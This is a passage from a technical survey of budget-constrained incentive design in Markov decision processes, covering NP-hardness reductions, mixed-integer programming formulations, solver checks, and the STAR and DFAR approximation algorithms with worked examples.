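The other source of difficulty is the jumps in the payoff, which also occur in the four-path example. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the bonuses on "left", the designer's payoff is

(1/3) · ( 0.8 · [b₁ ≥ 0.6] + 0.6 · [b₂ ≥ 0.5] + 0.6 · [b₃ ≥ 0.5] )

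where each square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The bonuses (0, 0.5, 0.5) bring in 0.4. If the budget falls to 0.99 and the designer trims both bonuses to 0.495, the payoff drops to zero. The best response to the smaller budget is to abandon both gadgets and buy gadget 1, for 0.8/3. Cutting the budget by 1% thus costs the designer a third of its payoff even after a complete redesign.

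Jumps alone do not make the problem hard, because a designer facing only four paths can check them all. But n gadgets give 2ⁿ selections, over a trillion for n = 40, and the slope of the payoff does not help the designer choose which one to try next.

### Which processes are easy and which are hard

The design problem becomes easy if we fix the target policy or restrict the process enough. The table shows which cases are easy and which are hard for a posted budget.

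| Problem | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Induce one given policy in any process | polynomial time | a linear program finds the cheapest bonuses |
| Find the best policy in a deterministic tree | polynomial time | there is only one path to each leaf |
| Find the best policy in a tree with random transitions | NP-hard | the gadgets form such a tree |
| Find the best policy in a deterministic process with shared states | NP-hard | choosing a path can encode a knapsack |

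In a deterministic tree, every policy leads from the root to a single leaf. As Ben-Porat and colleagues point out, the designer therefore only has to choose a leaf, and there are no more leaves than states. The bonus needed to induce a path equals the reward the agent gives up by following it, so the designer can choose the best path that needs a bonus of at most B.

Random transitions rule out this shortcut even in a two-level tree. The agent may end up in any gadget, so a policy consists of one choice for each gadget, and all the choices share the same budget.

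Shared states make the problem hard even without randomness. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the weight-constrained shortest path problem, where every edge of a graph has a cost and a weight, and the task is to find the lowest-cost path whose total weight is at most W. The proof turns each edge into a state-action pair, with the designer's reward equal to minus the cost and the agent's reward equal to minus the weight. The designer therefore prefers the lowest-cost path, while the agent takes the lightest path by default. The budget B is the amount by which a path's weight may exceed that minimum.

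The proof does not show how to make the agent's path end at the required destination within the horizon. The chain of Zhang and Parkes solves this problem. Without discounting, the chain is a deterministic process with shared states in which every path has the same length and ends in the same state. The posted budget needed for a path is the agent's loss, which is the total weight of the items taken, so choosing the best path is again a knapsack problem.

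The chain also shows why deterministic trees are easy. With 30 items, it has 62 states because paths that separate can meet again. A tree that kept these paths apart would need more than a billion leaves. Checking every leaf takes time proportional to the size of the tree, but the tree is exponentially larger than the chain it represents.

### Deducting payments instead of capping them

Zhang and Parkes also consider a designer who maximises its own value minus the expected payout. This problem is still NP-hard if the cap remains. To show this, they raise the designer's reward for item i in the chain from v_i to v_i + c_i, with the same scaling for discounting as before. After paying c_i, the designer keeps v_i, so it faces the original knapsack problem. Without a cap, this construction fails because the designer can pay for every item. They left the complexity of the uncapped problem open.

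For bonuses on state-action pairs, there is a short argument, not taken from their paper, that the uncapped problem is easy. The smallest expected payout that induces a policy π is the agent's loss, V(π₀; r) − V(π; r). After paying it, the designer keeps

V(π; g) − [ V(π₀; r) − V(π; r) ] = V(π; r + g) − V(π₀; r)

The last term does not depend on π, so the designer needs a policy that is optimal for the sum of the two reward functions. Finding one is an ordinary planning problem, and the local bonuses can then induce that policy. In the four-path example, the combined rewards are 10, 10.5, 10 and 11, in the order of that example's table. The designer should choose the path to s₅, pay 2 and keep 3.

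This does not fully answer Zhang and Parkes's question, because they attach bonuses to states. State bonuses cannot induce every policy, and they may leave the agent with more than its default value, in which case inducing a policy uses more of the budget than the formula gives.

Later papers treat related problems without a budget cap. In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) study a designer who wants the agent to reach a target with the highest possible probability at the lowest expected cost. They mainly consider an agent that looks only at its immediate reward. A designer who knows the agent's reward function can find the best incentives in polynomial time, but if the designer knows only a list of possible reward functions, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-hard.

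When the designer cannot see the agent's actions and has to pay for outcomes, *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method for a designer who chooses the best contract afresh at each step. In *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) instead let the designer commit to a payment scheme in advance. They prove that if payments can depend only on the time step and the current transition, even getting within some fixed percentage of the best scheme is NP-hard.

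Surprisingly, optimising over a larger class of schemes, in which payments can also depend on how the agent reached its current state, is easier. Bollini and colleagues can approximate the best such scheme in polynomial time. These schemes let the designer withhold later pay if the agent skips an earlier action. In their example, the designer has to pay the agent enough in a late state to leave it a surplus of 1/4. The designer can make that surplus conditional on an earlier action that costs the agent 1/4, and then doesn't have to pay for that action separately. This raises the designer's payoff from 2 to 2.25.

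Designing contracts can be hard even without a long sequence of decisions. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the designer can pay to inspect signals about what the agent did, and approximating the designer's best payoff to within any constant factor is NP-hard. The proof depends on the agent's actions being hidden, so it does not apply to a designer who can attach a bonus directly to an action.

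### How close a fast algorithm can come

The knapsack problem is only weakly NP-hard, meaning it is hard only when the numbers have many digits. In the three-gadget instance, all costs are multiples of 0.1, so a budget of 1 allows only eleven spending levels. An algorithm can go through the gadgets one by one and record the best total value at each level. After the first two gadgets, the best value is 0.6 at level 0.5 and 0.8 from level 0.6 upwards. At level 1.0, the algorithm can either keep the 0.8 or add the third gadget's value of 0.6 to the best value at level 0.5. The second option gives 1.2, the optimum.

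This takes a number of steps proportional to the number of gadgets times the number of levels. Each extra decimal place in the costs multiplies the levels by ten, so the method is slow only for very precise numbers. Rounding the numbers turns it into a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), which for any ε finds a solution within a fraction ε of the best, in time polynomial in the number of items and in 1/ε. *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (2025) treats this scheme as so well established that neither party to a contract would accept a worse one.

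The knapsack reductions therefore leave open whether a fast algorithm could come arbitrarily close to the best design in every process. Ben-Porat and colleagues give such algorithms for trees and for deterministic processes, using a slightly larger budget, and leave more general classes to future work. Zhang and Fang (2026), in *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, still describe that work as limited to instances that allow such algorithms.

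For a posted budget, a different reduction shows that no such algorithm exists for processes with both random transitions and shared states, unless P = NP. This reduction is not from any of the papers, but it borrows Bollini and colleagues' idea of letting many states lead to the same later state. It starts from the maximum coverage problem, in which we are given a collection of sets and a number k, and must choose k sets that together contain as many elements as possible.

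The process is a larger version of the earlier example with a shared state. It starts at random in one of N states, one for each element. The agent can again exit for a reward of 1 or move for a reward of 0, but it can now move to the state of any set that contains the element. The only action there is "finish". The designer gets 1 whenever the agent moves, and the budget is k.

As before, a single bonus of 1 on "finish" is enough for every element of the set, so a designer with a budget of k can do this for any k sets. Splitting the bonus between "finish" and the moves into the set's state does not reduce the total. If the agent moves to that state from m ≥ 1 elements and the bonus on "finish" is x < 1, each of the m moves needs a further bonus of at least 1 − x. The designer then spends at least x + m(1 − x) on that set, which is at least 1. The agent can therefore use at most k sets, and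 the designer's best payoff is the maximum coverage divided by N.

Feige proved in 1998 that approximating maximum coverage to within any factor better than 1 − 1/e, about 63%, is NP-hard. The same limit applies to the designer, even with a slightly larger budget. In Feige's hard instances, the best k sets cover either all the elements or at most about 63% of them, and in the second case 10% more sets cover at most about 70%. Approximation is also NP-hard in admissible policy teaching, a related problem discussed later with agents that optimise imperfectly.

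These results all describe the worst case, and particular instances can be much easier. For example, if every gadget costs the same, the designer can buy them in descending order of value until the budget runs out. The proofs also don't show how often hard instances arise in applications such as coupons for drivers or decoys in a network. Looking for the exact optimum can therefore still be worthwhile for a process of moderate size.

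## Exact solutions by mixed-integer programming

The usual way to find the exact optimum is to write the design problem, including the agent's response, as one mixed-integer linear program. This is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are binary (0 or 1), and each represents a yes-or-no fact about the agent, such as whether it takes action a in state s.

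### How a solver finds the optimum

The three-gadget instance is small enough to follow by hand. Let xᵢ be 1 if the designer allocates the bonus required for gadget i and 0 if not. The program maximises (0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.6x₃)/3 subject to 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ ≤ 1.

Solvers use a method called branch and bound, which first drops the requirement that the variables be whole numbers. This leaves an ordinary linear program called the relaxation. Its solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, with value 1.28/3 ≈ 0.427. An agent that responded proportionally to bonuses would give this payoff, and no real design can exceed it.

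Since x₂ is fractional, the solver splits the problem into branches with x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 0. In the first branch, the relaxation sets x₁ = 5/6, so the solver splits again on x₁. Adding gadget 1 to gadget 2 would exceed the budget, and leaving it out gives gadgets 2 and 3, worth 0.40. The solver now has a feasible design worth 0.40 and a proof that no design is worth more than 0.427. It then searches the x₂ = 0 branch, finds nothing better than 0.40 and stops.

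With three gadgets, this takes as long as checking all eight selections. It saves time on larger problems because the solver can discard a branch as soon as its relaxation is worth no more than the best design found so far. With 40 gadgets, discarding a branch after ten splits removes 2³⁰ selections, about a billion. Solvers also lower the bounds by adding constraints that exclude fractional solutions but no integer ones. The worst-case running time is still exponential, but many instances of moderate size have bounds tight enough for the solver to finish.

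### The 2008 program, block by block

In the three-gadget instance, we knew in advance which bonus each choice requires. In a general process, the bonus that makes an action attractive depends on what the agent does later, so the program has to include the agent's planning problem. Zhang and Parkes do this for bonuses b(s) and rewards r(s) and g(s) that depend only on the state, with a cap B on the expected payout.

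Their first block marks the agent's action. For every state and action there is a binary variable x(s,a), with

Σ_a x(s,a) = 1 for every s.

A second block makes the marked action optimal for the agent:

- Q(s,a) = r(s) + b(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s,a,s′) · V(s′)
- V(s) ≥ Q(s,a)
- V(s) ≤ Q(s,a) + M · (1 − x(s,a))

Here M is a large constant, hence the name "big-M". If x(s,a) = 1, the last term vanishes and the two inequalities force V(s) = Q(s,a). Since V(s) is also at least the Q-value of every other action, the marked action is best. If x(s,a) = 0, the last inequality is too loose to have any effect.

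The third block computes the designer's value under the marked policy:

- Q_g(s,a) = g(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s,a,s′) · V_g(s′)
- Q_g(s,a) − M_g · (1 − x(s,a)) ≤ V_g(s) ≤ Q_g(s,a) + M_g · (1 − x(s,a))

Without big-M, the constraint would be V_g(s) = Σ_a x(s,a) · Q_g(s,a), which is nonlinear because it multiplies unknowns together. The constant appears on both sides because the agent may not choose the action the designer prefers, so V_g(s) may be above or below the Q-values of the other actions.

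The payout block has the same form, with b(s) in place of g(s). It gives V_b(s), the total bonus the agent expects to collect from state s onwards. The budget constraint is V_b(s₀) ≤ B, and each bonus lies between 0 and a ceiling b_max. The program maximises V_g(s₀).

If two actions tie for the agent, the solver can mark the one that gives the designer more, so the program assumes that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour. Zhang and Parkes give an optional constraint that makes the agent strictly prefer the marked action. Replacing g(s) with g(s) − b(s) deducts payments from the designer's value and keeps the program linear.

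The constants must be large enough to switch a constraint off, but any excess slows the solver down. Zhang and Parkes set them to

- M = (b_max + max r − min r)/(1 − γ)
- M_g = (max g − min g)/(1 − γ)
- M_b = b_max/(1 − γ)

M is the gap in discounted return between receiving the highest possible reward forever and receiving the lowest forever, so the difference between V(s) and Q(s,a) cannot exceed it. If the agent's rewards lie between −1 and 2 and bonuses can be at most 1, M is about 13 with γ = 0.7, the discount factor in Zhang and Parkes's experiments, and 400 with γ = 0.99.

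Large constants weaken the relaxation. If the solver sets x(s,a) to one half for each of two actions, V_g(s) can exceed both actions' Q-values by M_g/2. The relaxation then greatly overestimates what the designer can achieve with any real policy, so the solver can discard few branches.

### A program built from occupancy measures

*Optimal Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense with Deception in Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives a later formulation, which describes the agent by how often it uses each state-action pair. Wu and colleagues restate this formulation as the standard solution that their robust design improves on.

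For fixed bonuses, the agent's planning problem is itself a linear program. Let m(s,a) be the occupancy measure and ρ(s) the probability of starting in s. The agent solves:

- maximise Σ_{s,a} m(s,a) · (r(s,a) + b(s))
- subject to m(s,a) ≥ 0
- Σ_a m(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s′,a′,s) · m(s′,a′) for every s

The equation is a balance condition. The agent leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere, with discounting.

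Every linear program has a companion, its dual, with the same optimal value. In this case the unknowns of the dual are the values v(s), and the dual minimises Σ ρ(s) · v(s) subject to

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + b(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s,a,s′) · v(s′) for every s and a.

Write d(s,a) for the left side minus the right, which is the agent's loss from taking a in s. A feasible m and a feasible v are both optimal exactly when

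m(s,a) · d(s,a) = 0 for every s and a.

This condition, called complementary slackness, means that the agent takes only actions that are optimal for it. The condition replaces the inner optimisation problem with a list of equations, so the designer can choose b, m and v together to maximise Σ m(s,a) · g(s,a).

The products are still not linear, so one more binary variable z(s,a) is needed for each pair:

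- m(s,a) ≤ z(s,a)/(1 − γ)
- d(s,a) ≤ M · (1 − z(s,a))

Setting z(s,a) = 1 lets the agent use the action but forces the loss to be zero, while z(s,a) = 0 allows a positive loss but prevents the agent from using the action. The constant 1/(1 − γ) is large enough because the occupancies sum to exactly that. Ma and colleagues instead pass each occupancy and its matching loss to Gurobi, a commercial solver, as a "special ordered set", in which at most one of the two may be nonzero. The solver then branches on that choice directly, so the designer doesn't have to supply a constant.

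Consider the four-path example with no discounting and a bonus on the action "left" in s₁. If the bonus is 1, both actions in s₁ have zero loss, so the agent may go left with any probability p, and the designer gets 2 + 1.5p. The solver maximises this by setting p = 1, which gives 3.5. If the bonus is 0.99, "left" has a loss of 0.01, so its occupancy must be zero and the designer gets 2.

### Comparing the two programs

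For a process with 20 states and 5 actions, the two programs are similar in size. The counts below assume bonuses on states and a posted budget. They leave out bounds on single variables and treat the Q-values and losses as shorthand instead of separate unknowns.

| | Zhang and Parkes | Ma and colleagues, with binary variables |
|---|---|---|
| Binary variables | 100 | 100 |
| Continuous variables | 60 | 140 |
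| Constraints | 421 | 321 |
| Meaning of a binary variable | the agent takes this action | the agent may take this action |
| Randomised policies | excluded | allowed |

The occupancy program needs no separate block for the designer's value, because that value is already linear in m. It has to mark an optimal action only in states the agent reaches, whereas the 2008 program has to mark one in every state.

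Allowing randomised policies does not help the designer under a posted budget. Wu and colleagues prove that if the solver returns a randomised policy, picking any one of the actions it uses in each state gives a deterministic policy that is just as good for both parties. This holds because the randomised policy is a weighted average of these deterministic policies, none of which can give the designer more than the optimum. If their average equals the optimum, each of them must too.

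This argument fails for a cap on the expected payout, because the agent's policy then affects how much of the budget the designer uses. (The example and the two observations that follow are not from either paper.) In the three-gadget instance with a payout cap of 1/3, the designer can post the full bonuses in gadgets 1 and 2. If the agent always goes left in gadget 1 and goes left four fifths of the time in gadget 2, the expected payout is exactly 1/3 and the designer gets 1.28/3, more than any deterministic policy gives. With bonuses on state-action pairs, the design problem becomes an ordinary linear program that maximises the designer's value over all m for which the agent's loss is at most B. But this relies on an indifferent agent mixing its actions in exactly the proportions the designer wants. To avoid this assumption, the designer can add the constraint Σ_a z(s,a) ≤ 1 for every state,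 which restricts the solution to deterministic policies and makes the problem hard again.

The payout cap itself looks like a problem for the occupancy program, since Σ m(s,a) · b(s) multiplies two unknowns. However, the payout equals the agent's total value minus what it earns from its own rewards, and at an optimum the agent's total value is Σ ρ(s) · v(s). The cap is therefore a single linear constraint:

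Σ_s ρ(s) · v(s) − Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) · m(s,a) ≤ B

The 2008 program needs 20 more unknowns and 200 more constraints for the same cap.

Both programs are easy to extend if the additions are linear. Zhang and Parkes treat the agent's rewards as unknowns when the designer has to infer them, and Wu and colleagues build a program that maximises the margin. Softmax responses make the agent's objective nonlinear, so Ma and colleagues use a gradient method instead.

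### From 20 states to 100

Zhang and Parkes tested their program on a grid model of a child walking home from school. The child can move in four directions or stay put, and likes to stop at the park. The parents want the child to get home, preferably without stopping there. CPLEX 10.1, running on a 2.4 GHz Pentium IV with 2 GB of memory, took about 20 seconds to solve problems with 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes to solve problems with 20.

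Zhang and Parkes describe the growth in solving time as apparently exponential. Judging by their figures, the time roughly doubled with each added state. At that rate, a process with 36 states would have taken more than half a year. Instances were faster to solve when the rewards made the best target policy easy to find, for example because a state near the start was worth a lot to the designer.

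These times are now out of date, and the best recent evidence comes from decoy placement, the network-security problem mentioned earlier, in which the bonus is the apparent value of a decoy. In Ma and colleagues' model, the attack ends when the attacker reaches a real target or a decoy, and the defender gets a reward of 1 if it is a decoy. The defender can also use a second budget to penalize chosen attack actions, which adds only one set of unknowns to the program.

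Good placement can make a large difference. In the companion paper *Optimal Decoy Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense in Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2023) test a small attack graph with one real target and two decoys. The attacker reached the real target 60.33% of the time when the decoys had no apparent value, and 8.63% of the time when the defender had a budget of 3 to spend on them. They computed the design with a gradient method, which can stop at a local optimum. The method took 23 seconds on a 36-state grid and 186 seconds on a 100-state grid.

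Wu and colleagues used Gurobi 11 on a MacBook Air to solve mixed-integer programs for decoy problems on grids of the same two sizes. They report times only for the margin program, which is larger than the plain one and which they solve by testing candidate margins one at a time. Each test took 0.2 to 354 seconds on the 36-state grid and 1.9 to 85 seconds on the 100-state grid, and a full run usually needed 10 to 20 tests. The slowest test was on the smaller grid, so the number of states predicts running time poorly. Tests took longest when the candidate margin was slightly above the largest achievable one.

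The improvement since 2008 should not all be credited to better solvers, because the problems also differed. Wu and colleagues let the defender place value in only two or three states, while the parents in the earlier experiment could put a bonus on every state. The tighter limit probably means the designer can produce far fewer distinct responses. A 100-state grid with three decoys may well be easier to solve than a 30-state process with bonuses everywhere, but neither group ran the other's instances.

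Researchers have used the same technique for other decisions in related security problems. In *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (2018), the defender chooses how the machines in a network respond to an attacker's scans, and a mixed-integer program finds the best scheme. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), Kouam and Rass choose which nodes of a network to protect with detectors. They tested their methods on attack graphs of a computer network and two industrial robots, and the optimised placements clearly beat simple rules of thumb. Big-M constraints are also still used for attackers who make a single decision, as in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026), which handles several types of attacker in one program.

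### Checking a solution

The accuracy of a solver's answer depends on the constants and tolerances used, so a designer should check it with separate calculations. The most important check is to add the bonuses to the agent's rewards and solve the agent's planning problem again without the binary variables. The intended policy should reach the agent's best value, because otherwise the agent will follow a different policy.

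The intended policy may not be the only optimal one. The designer can find the worst alternative with a linear program that minimises Σ m(s,a) · g(s,a) over all policies whose value to the agent is within a small ε of the best. Wu and colleagues use this test with ε above zero, because rounding errors can make the program infeasible when ε is zero. On their attack graph, the plain program predicted a value of 0.655 for the defender, but the worst nearly optimal response gave only 0.248. On the 36-state grid, the value fell from a predicted 0.433 to 0.398, even with ε at one ten-millionth. On the 100-state grid there was almost no difference.

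The attack-graph design used only 1.218 of its budget of 4. The rest could have strengthened the attacker's preference, but the plain program's objective does not reward this.

The solver may also return bonuses that are larger than necessary. Once the policy is known, the linear program for one policy gives the smallest bonuses that induce it. The designer should add up the posted total and calculate the expected payout from the occupancy measure. If the budget caps the payout, it is worth finding the largest payout over all the agent's optimal policies, because the program applies the cap only to the intended policy.

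A big-M constant can be too small or too large. If M is too small, the program silently excludes valid designs. In the four-path example, M = 0.5 would rule out every design in which some action loses the agent more than 0.5, including the design with no bonuses. An action marked 0 whose loss is exactly M is a warning sign. If M is too large, rounding can cause errors. Gurobi by default accepts a binary variable within 0.00001 of a whole number, so with M = 1,000,000 an action that counts as "chosen" could lose the agent as much as 10, compared with 0.004 when M = 400. Fixing every binary variable at exactly 0 or 1 and solving the remaining linear program again exposes this error.

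The designer should check the optimality gap, which is the difference between the solver's upper bound and the value of the best design found, usually given as a percentage of that value. In the three-gadget instance, the gap was about 7% when the solver first found a design with value 0.40, although that design was already optimal. If the solver runs out of time on a large process, it still returns its best design and the gap, so the designer knows the most a better design could add.

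## Fast approximations for trees and deterministic processes

A solver may need exponential time to find the exact optimum, so a designer with a large process may prefer a fast algorithm that is guaranteed to come close. Ben-Porat and colleagues give one for each of two classes of process. STAR ("Stochastic Trees principal-Agent Reward shaping") handles trees with random transitions. One application they suggest is supply chains, where early purchasing decisions affect manufacturing and distribution later. DFAR ("Deterministic Finite horizon principal-Agent Reward shaping") handles processes with a fixed number of steps and no randomness, such as planning problems in robotics. The design problem is NP-hard in both classes, so both algorithms save time by rounding numbers to a grid. A coarser grid makes them faster but less accurate.

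### STAR: dividing a budget among the branches of a tree

An agent that plans for itself can work backwards from the end of the process using one number per state, the state's value. The designer needs more than one, because a later state is worth more to the designer if there is more budget left to spend there. STAR therefore fills in a table with an entry U(s,c) for each state s and budget level c. The entry is the most the designer can get from s onwards with at most c to spend on bonuses in s and the states below it. The budget levels run from 0 to the full budget in steps of ε.

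This works because, by the indifference result for trees, the bonus needed for action a in state s does not depend on any bonuses further down the tree. It is always the local bonus from the earlier formula, which is the agent's loss ℓ(s,a) from departing once from its default policy π₀.

STAR starts at the leaves, where the process ends, and works up to the start state. In each state it does two things:

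1. For every action a and level c, it finds the best way to divide c among the states that a can lead to. This gives W_a(s,c) = g(s,a) + max Σ_{s′} P(s,a,s′) · U(s′,c_{s′}), where the maximum is over all grid levels c_{s′} that add up to at most c.
2. It rounds ℓ(s,a) up to the next grid level, written ⌈ℓ(s,a)⌉, and sets that amount aside for the bonus on a. The table entry is U(s,c) = max_a W_a(s, c − ⌈ℓ(s,a)⌉), where the maximum is over the actions whose rounded loss is at most c. The default action needs no bonus, so it is always available.

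In the first step, there are over four trillion ways to divide a budget of 100 grid units among ten children. STAR avoids trying them all by adding the children one at a time, as in the knapsack method described earlier. For example, to find the best division among the first three children, it tries every amount for the third child and gives the rest to the first two, using the best division already computed for them. Adding a child this way takes about 5,000 trials.

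Once the table is complete, STAR recovers the bonuses by working down from the start state. It looks up the action and budget split that produced the entry for s₀, posts the bonus for that action, gives each child its share of the budget, and repeats these steps at each child. Each bonus is the exact loss ℓ(s,a), not the rounded one.

### A trace on a small tree

The following tree is not from the paper. In s₀ the agent can stop or go on. If it goes on, it reaches s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and there it can rest or work before the process ends. The grid step is 0.25.

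| State | Action | Agent's reward | Designer's reward | Agent's loss | Loss on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | stop | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| s₀ | go on | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| s₁ | rest | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s₁ | work | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| s₂ | rest | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ | work | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By default the agent stops, for an expected reward of 0.6. Going on and then resting has an expected reward of 0.4, so the loss from going on is 0.2.

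STAR fills in the columns of the next table from left to right. The fourth column is the designer's expected value after the agent goes on, before STAR sets aside the bonus for "go on".

| Budget level | U(s₁) | U(s₂) | After "go on", best division | U(s₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
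| 1.25 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At level 0.50 in the fourth column, the budget is enough to get the agent to work in s₁ or s₂, but not both. Working in s₂ is worth more, so the entry is half of 1. For the last column, we take the fourth-column entry one row up, because "go on" uses 0.25 of the budget, and compare it with the 0.2 that the designer gets if the agent stops.

Suppose B = 1. Getting the agent to go on and then work in either state requires bonuses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which use the whole budget and give the designer 0.8. Rounded up to the grid, these bonuses total 1.25, so STAR misses this design at level 1.00 and gets only 0.5. With a budget of 1.25, STAR finds the design worth 0.8. Since it posts exact losses rather than rounded ones, the bonuses still total 1, and the designer does not need the extra budget in this case.

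### What STAR guarantees

Rounding up wastes less than ε in each state. If the designer runs STAR with a budget of B + ε|S|, where |S| is the number of states, the best design for budget B still fits after rounding. STAR therefore finds a design at least as good. Setting ε = αB/|S| turns the extra budget into αB. In other words, STAR achieves the optimum for budget B with a budget of (1 + α)B, for any α > 0 the designer chooses. Ben-Porat and colleagues bound its running time by

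O( |A| · |S| · k · (|S|/α)³ )

where |A| is the number of actions and k is the largest number of children of any state. This is polynomial in the number of states and in 1/α, so they call STAR an FPTAS. The usual FPTAS for the knapsack problem stays within the capacity and gives up a little value, but STAR gives up no value and may exceed the budget.

For 100 states, 5 actions, two children per state and α = 0.1, the bound is about a trillion steps. This is too pessimistic because it counts a separate division of the budget for every level, when a single pass over the children is enough for all levels. Counting the pass once reduces the exponent from 3 to 2 and the bound to about a billion steps.

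If the designer cannot exceed a budget of B, running STAR with that budget guarantees only the optimum for a budget of B/(1 + α). This can be much lower than the optimum for B, because a small change in budget can change the payoff sharply. To avoid this, the designer can reverse the table and record, for each state and each level of designer value, the smallest posted total that achieves it. Rounding then loses a little of the designer's value, but the bonuses stay within the budget. This variant is not in the paper.

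The published pseudocode rounds losses down, while the text and the proof round them up. In the small tree, rounding down would turn the three losses into 0, 0.25 and 0.5. STAR would then report that the designer can get 0.8 with a budget of 0.75, although the bonuses it assigns total 1. Rounding down is acceptable if the designer runs STAR with the original budget B and allows for the overrun. With the theorem's enlarged budget, however, the total bonuses can exceed B by twice as much as intended.

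The guarantees for STAR and DFAR hold only if the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour, although Ben-Porat and colleagues state them for every best response to the bonuses. Both algorithms leave the agent exactly indifferent, so its default policy remains a best response and may give the designer far less than the guaranteed value.

### DFAR: keeping only undominated pairs

Without randomness, a policy amounts to a path, and by the affordability test a posted budget of B is enough to induce it exactly when it costs the agent at most B. The designer therefore needs the path with the highest designer value among those worth at least V(π₀; r) − B to the agent. DFAR describes each path by a pair of numbers, its value to the agent without bonuses and its value to the designer. It proceeds as follows:

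1. Give every terminal state the single pair (0, 0).
2. Take a state whose successors already have their pairs. For each action a, add (r(s,a), g(s,a)) to every pair of the next state.
3. Delete every dominated pair, meaning one for which another pair is at least as good for both parties and better for one of them. The remaining pairs form the Pareto frontier. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the start state has its pairs.
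4. At the start state, discard every pair in which the agent gets less than V(π₀; r) − B. Of the rest, choose the pair with the highest designer value.
5. Follow the path that produced this pair and post the bonus ℓ(s,a) on each step.

Deleting dominated pairs is safe because the remaining steps of any path through a state can be replaced with the better continuation. The new path is at least as good for the designer and doesn't need more bonuses than the original.

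Deletion alone does not keep the list short. In the chain of take-or-leave decisions, suppose item i has a weight and a value of 2^i. Every set of items then has a different total, and no set dominates another, so 30 items produce over a billion pairs. The list stays short if the rewards are multiples of ε between 0 and 1. Over H steps, the designer's total can then take at most H/ε + 1 different values, and for each of them only the pair that is best for the agent survives. In this case DFAR finds the exact optimum, in time

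O( |S| · |A| · (H/ε) · log(|A|H/ε) )

The rewards in the four-path example are all multiples of 0.5, so DFAR solves it exactly. The agent's value comes first in each pair.

| State | Pairs before deletion | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | (2, 1.5), (3, 0) | both |
| s₂ | (3, 0), (2, 2) | both |
| s₀ | (7, 3.5), (8, 2), (7, 3), (6, 5) | (8, 2), (7, 3.5), (6, 5) |

DFAR deletes (7, 3) because (7, 3.5) gives the agent the same reward and the designer more. With B = 1, the agent must get at least 8 − 1 = 7, which rules out (6, 5) and leaves (7, 3.5) as the designer's best option. To find the path, DFAR subtracts (5, 2), the rewards for going left in s₀, which leaves (2, 1.5), the pair for going left in s₁. The agent goes left in s₀ by default, so only the second step needs a bonus, which is 1.

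The algorithm does not use the budget until step 4, so a designer who has not chosen one can compute the frontier once and see what each budget would achieve.

If the rewards are not multiples of ε, DFAR rounds both reward functions. On each step, the designer can lose up to ε of value and need up to ε of extra budget. With a budget of B + Hε, DFAR is therefore within Hε of the best payoff for budget B. For example, suppose we round the four-path rewards down to whole numbers, so that ε = 1. The designer's 1.5 becomes 1, and the path to s₃ and the path through s₂ to s₄ both appear as (7, 3). DFAR may then choose the second path, which gives the designer 3 instead of 3.5, a loss of 0.5 compared with the 2 that the guarantee allows.

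Rounding one of the two reward functions is enough. If we round only the designer's rewards, each level of designer value still keeps just one pair, so the list stays short. The agent's values remain exact, so the budget check is exact too, and the designer loses at most Hε without exceeding the budget. If we instead round only the agent's rewards, the designer gets the full optimum for B with a budget of B + Hε. Neither variant is in the paper, but both improve on its guarantee and take about the same time.

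### When some bonuses use more budget than others

Ben-Porat and colleagues adapt both algorithms to the case in which a bonus of the same size costs more on some state-action pairs than on others. STAR sets aside the cost of the local bonus instead of its size, and DFAR adds the cost so far as a third number to each of its pairs of numbers. Ben-Porat and colleagues say that the proof for STAR applies unchanged and that DFAR keeps a similar guarantee.

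The four-path example contradicts this. Suppose a unit of bonus on "right" in s₀ costs 3 and a unit anywhere else costs 1. For the designer's favourite path, the local bonuses are 1 on "right" in s₀ and 1 on "right" in s₂, which cost 4 in total. Posting both units on "right" in s₂ induces the same path and costs only 2. With a budget of 2, the adapted algorithms consider only the local bonuses and return the path worth 3.5, although the designer could get 5. (For STAR, we first have to split s₄ into two end states to make the process a tree.) The local bonuses have the smallest posted total in a tree, but they are not always the cheapest when costs differ.

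### States with several parents, and cycles

STAR requires every state except the first to have only one parent. Ben-Porat and colleagues explain that STAR would otherwise give a shared state a separate budget for each parent. Suppose the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third, where the designer wants the agent to take an action that lowers its reward by 0.5. STAR would set aside a budget of 0.5 for each parent, although the designer has to post the bonus only once.

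The two plans can also conflict. If STAR gives 0.5 to the first parent and nothing to the second, it computes its table as if the agent takes the wanted action only when it arrives from the first parent, but a bonus on a state-action pair cannot depend on where the agent came from.

Both problems require random transitions as well as shared states, which the paper does not make clear. In a deterministic process, each action leads to only one state, so there is nothing to divide. The agent follows a single path and enters each state on it from one parent. STAR's calculation then reduces to

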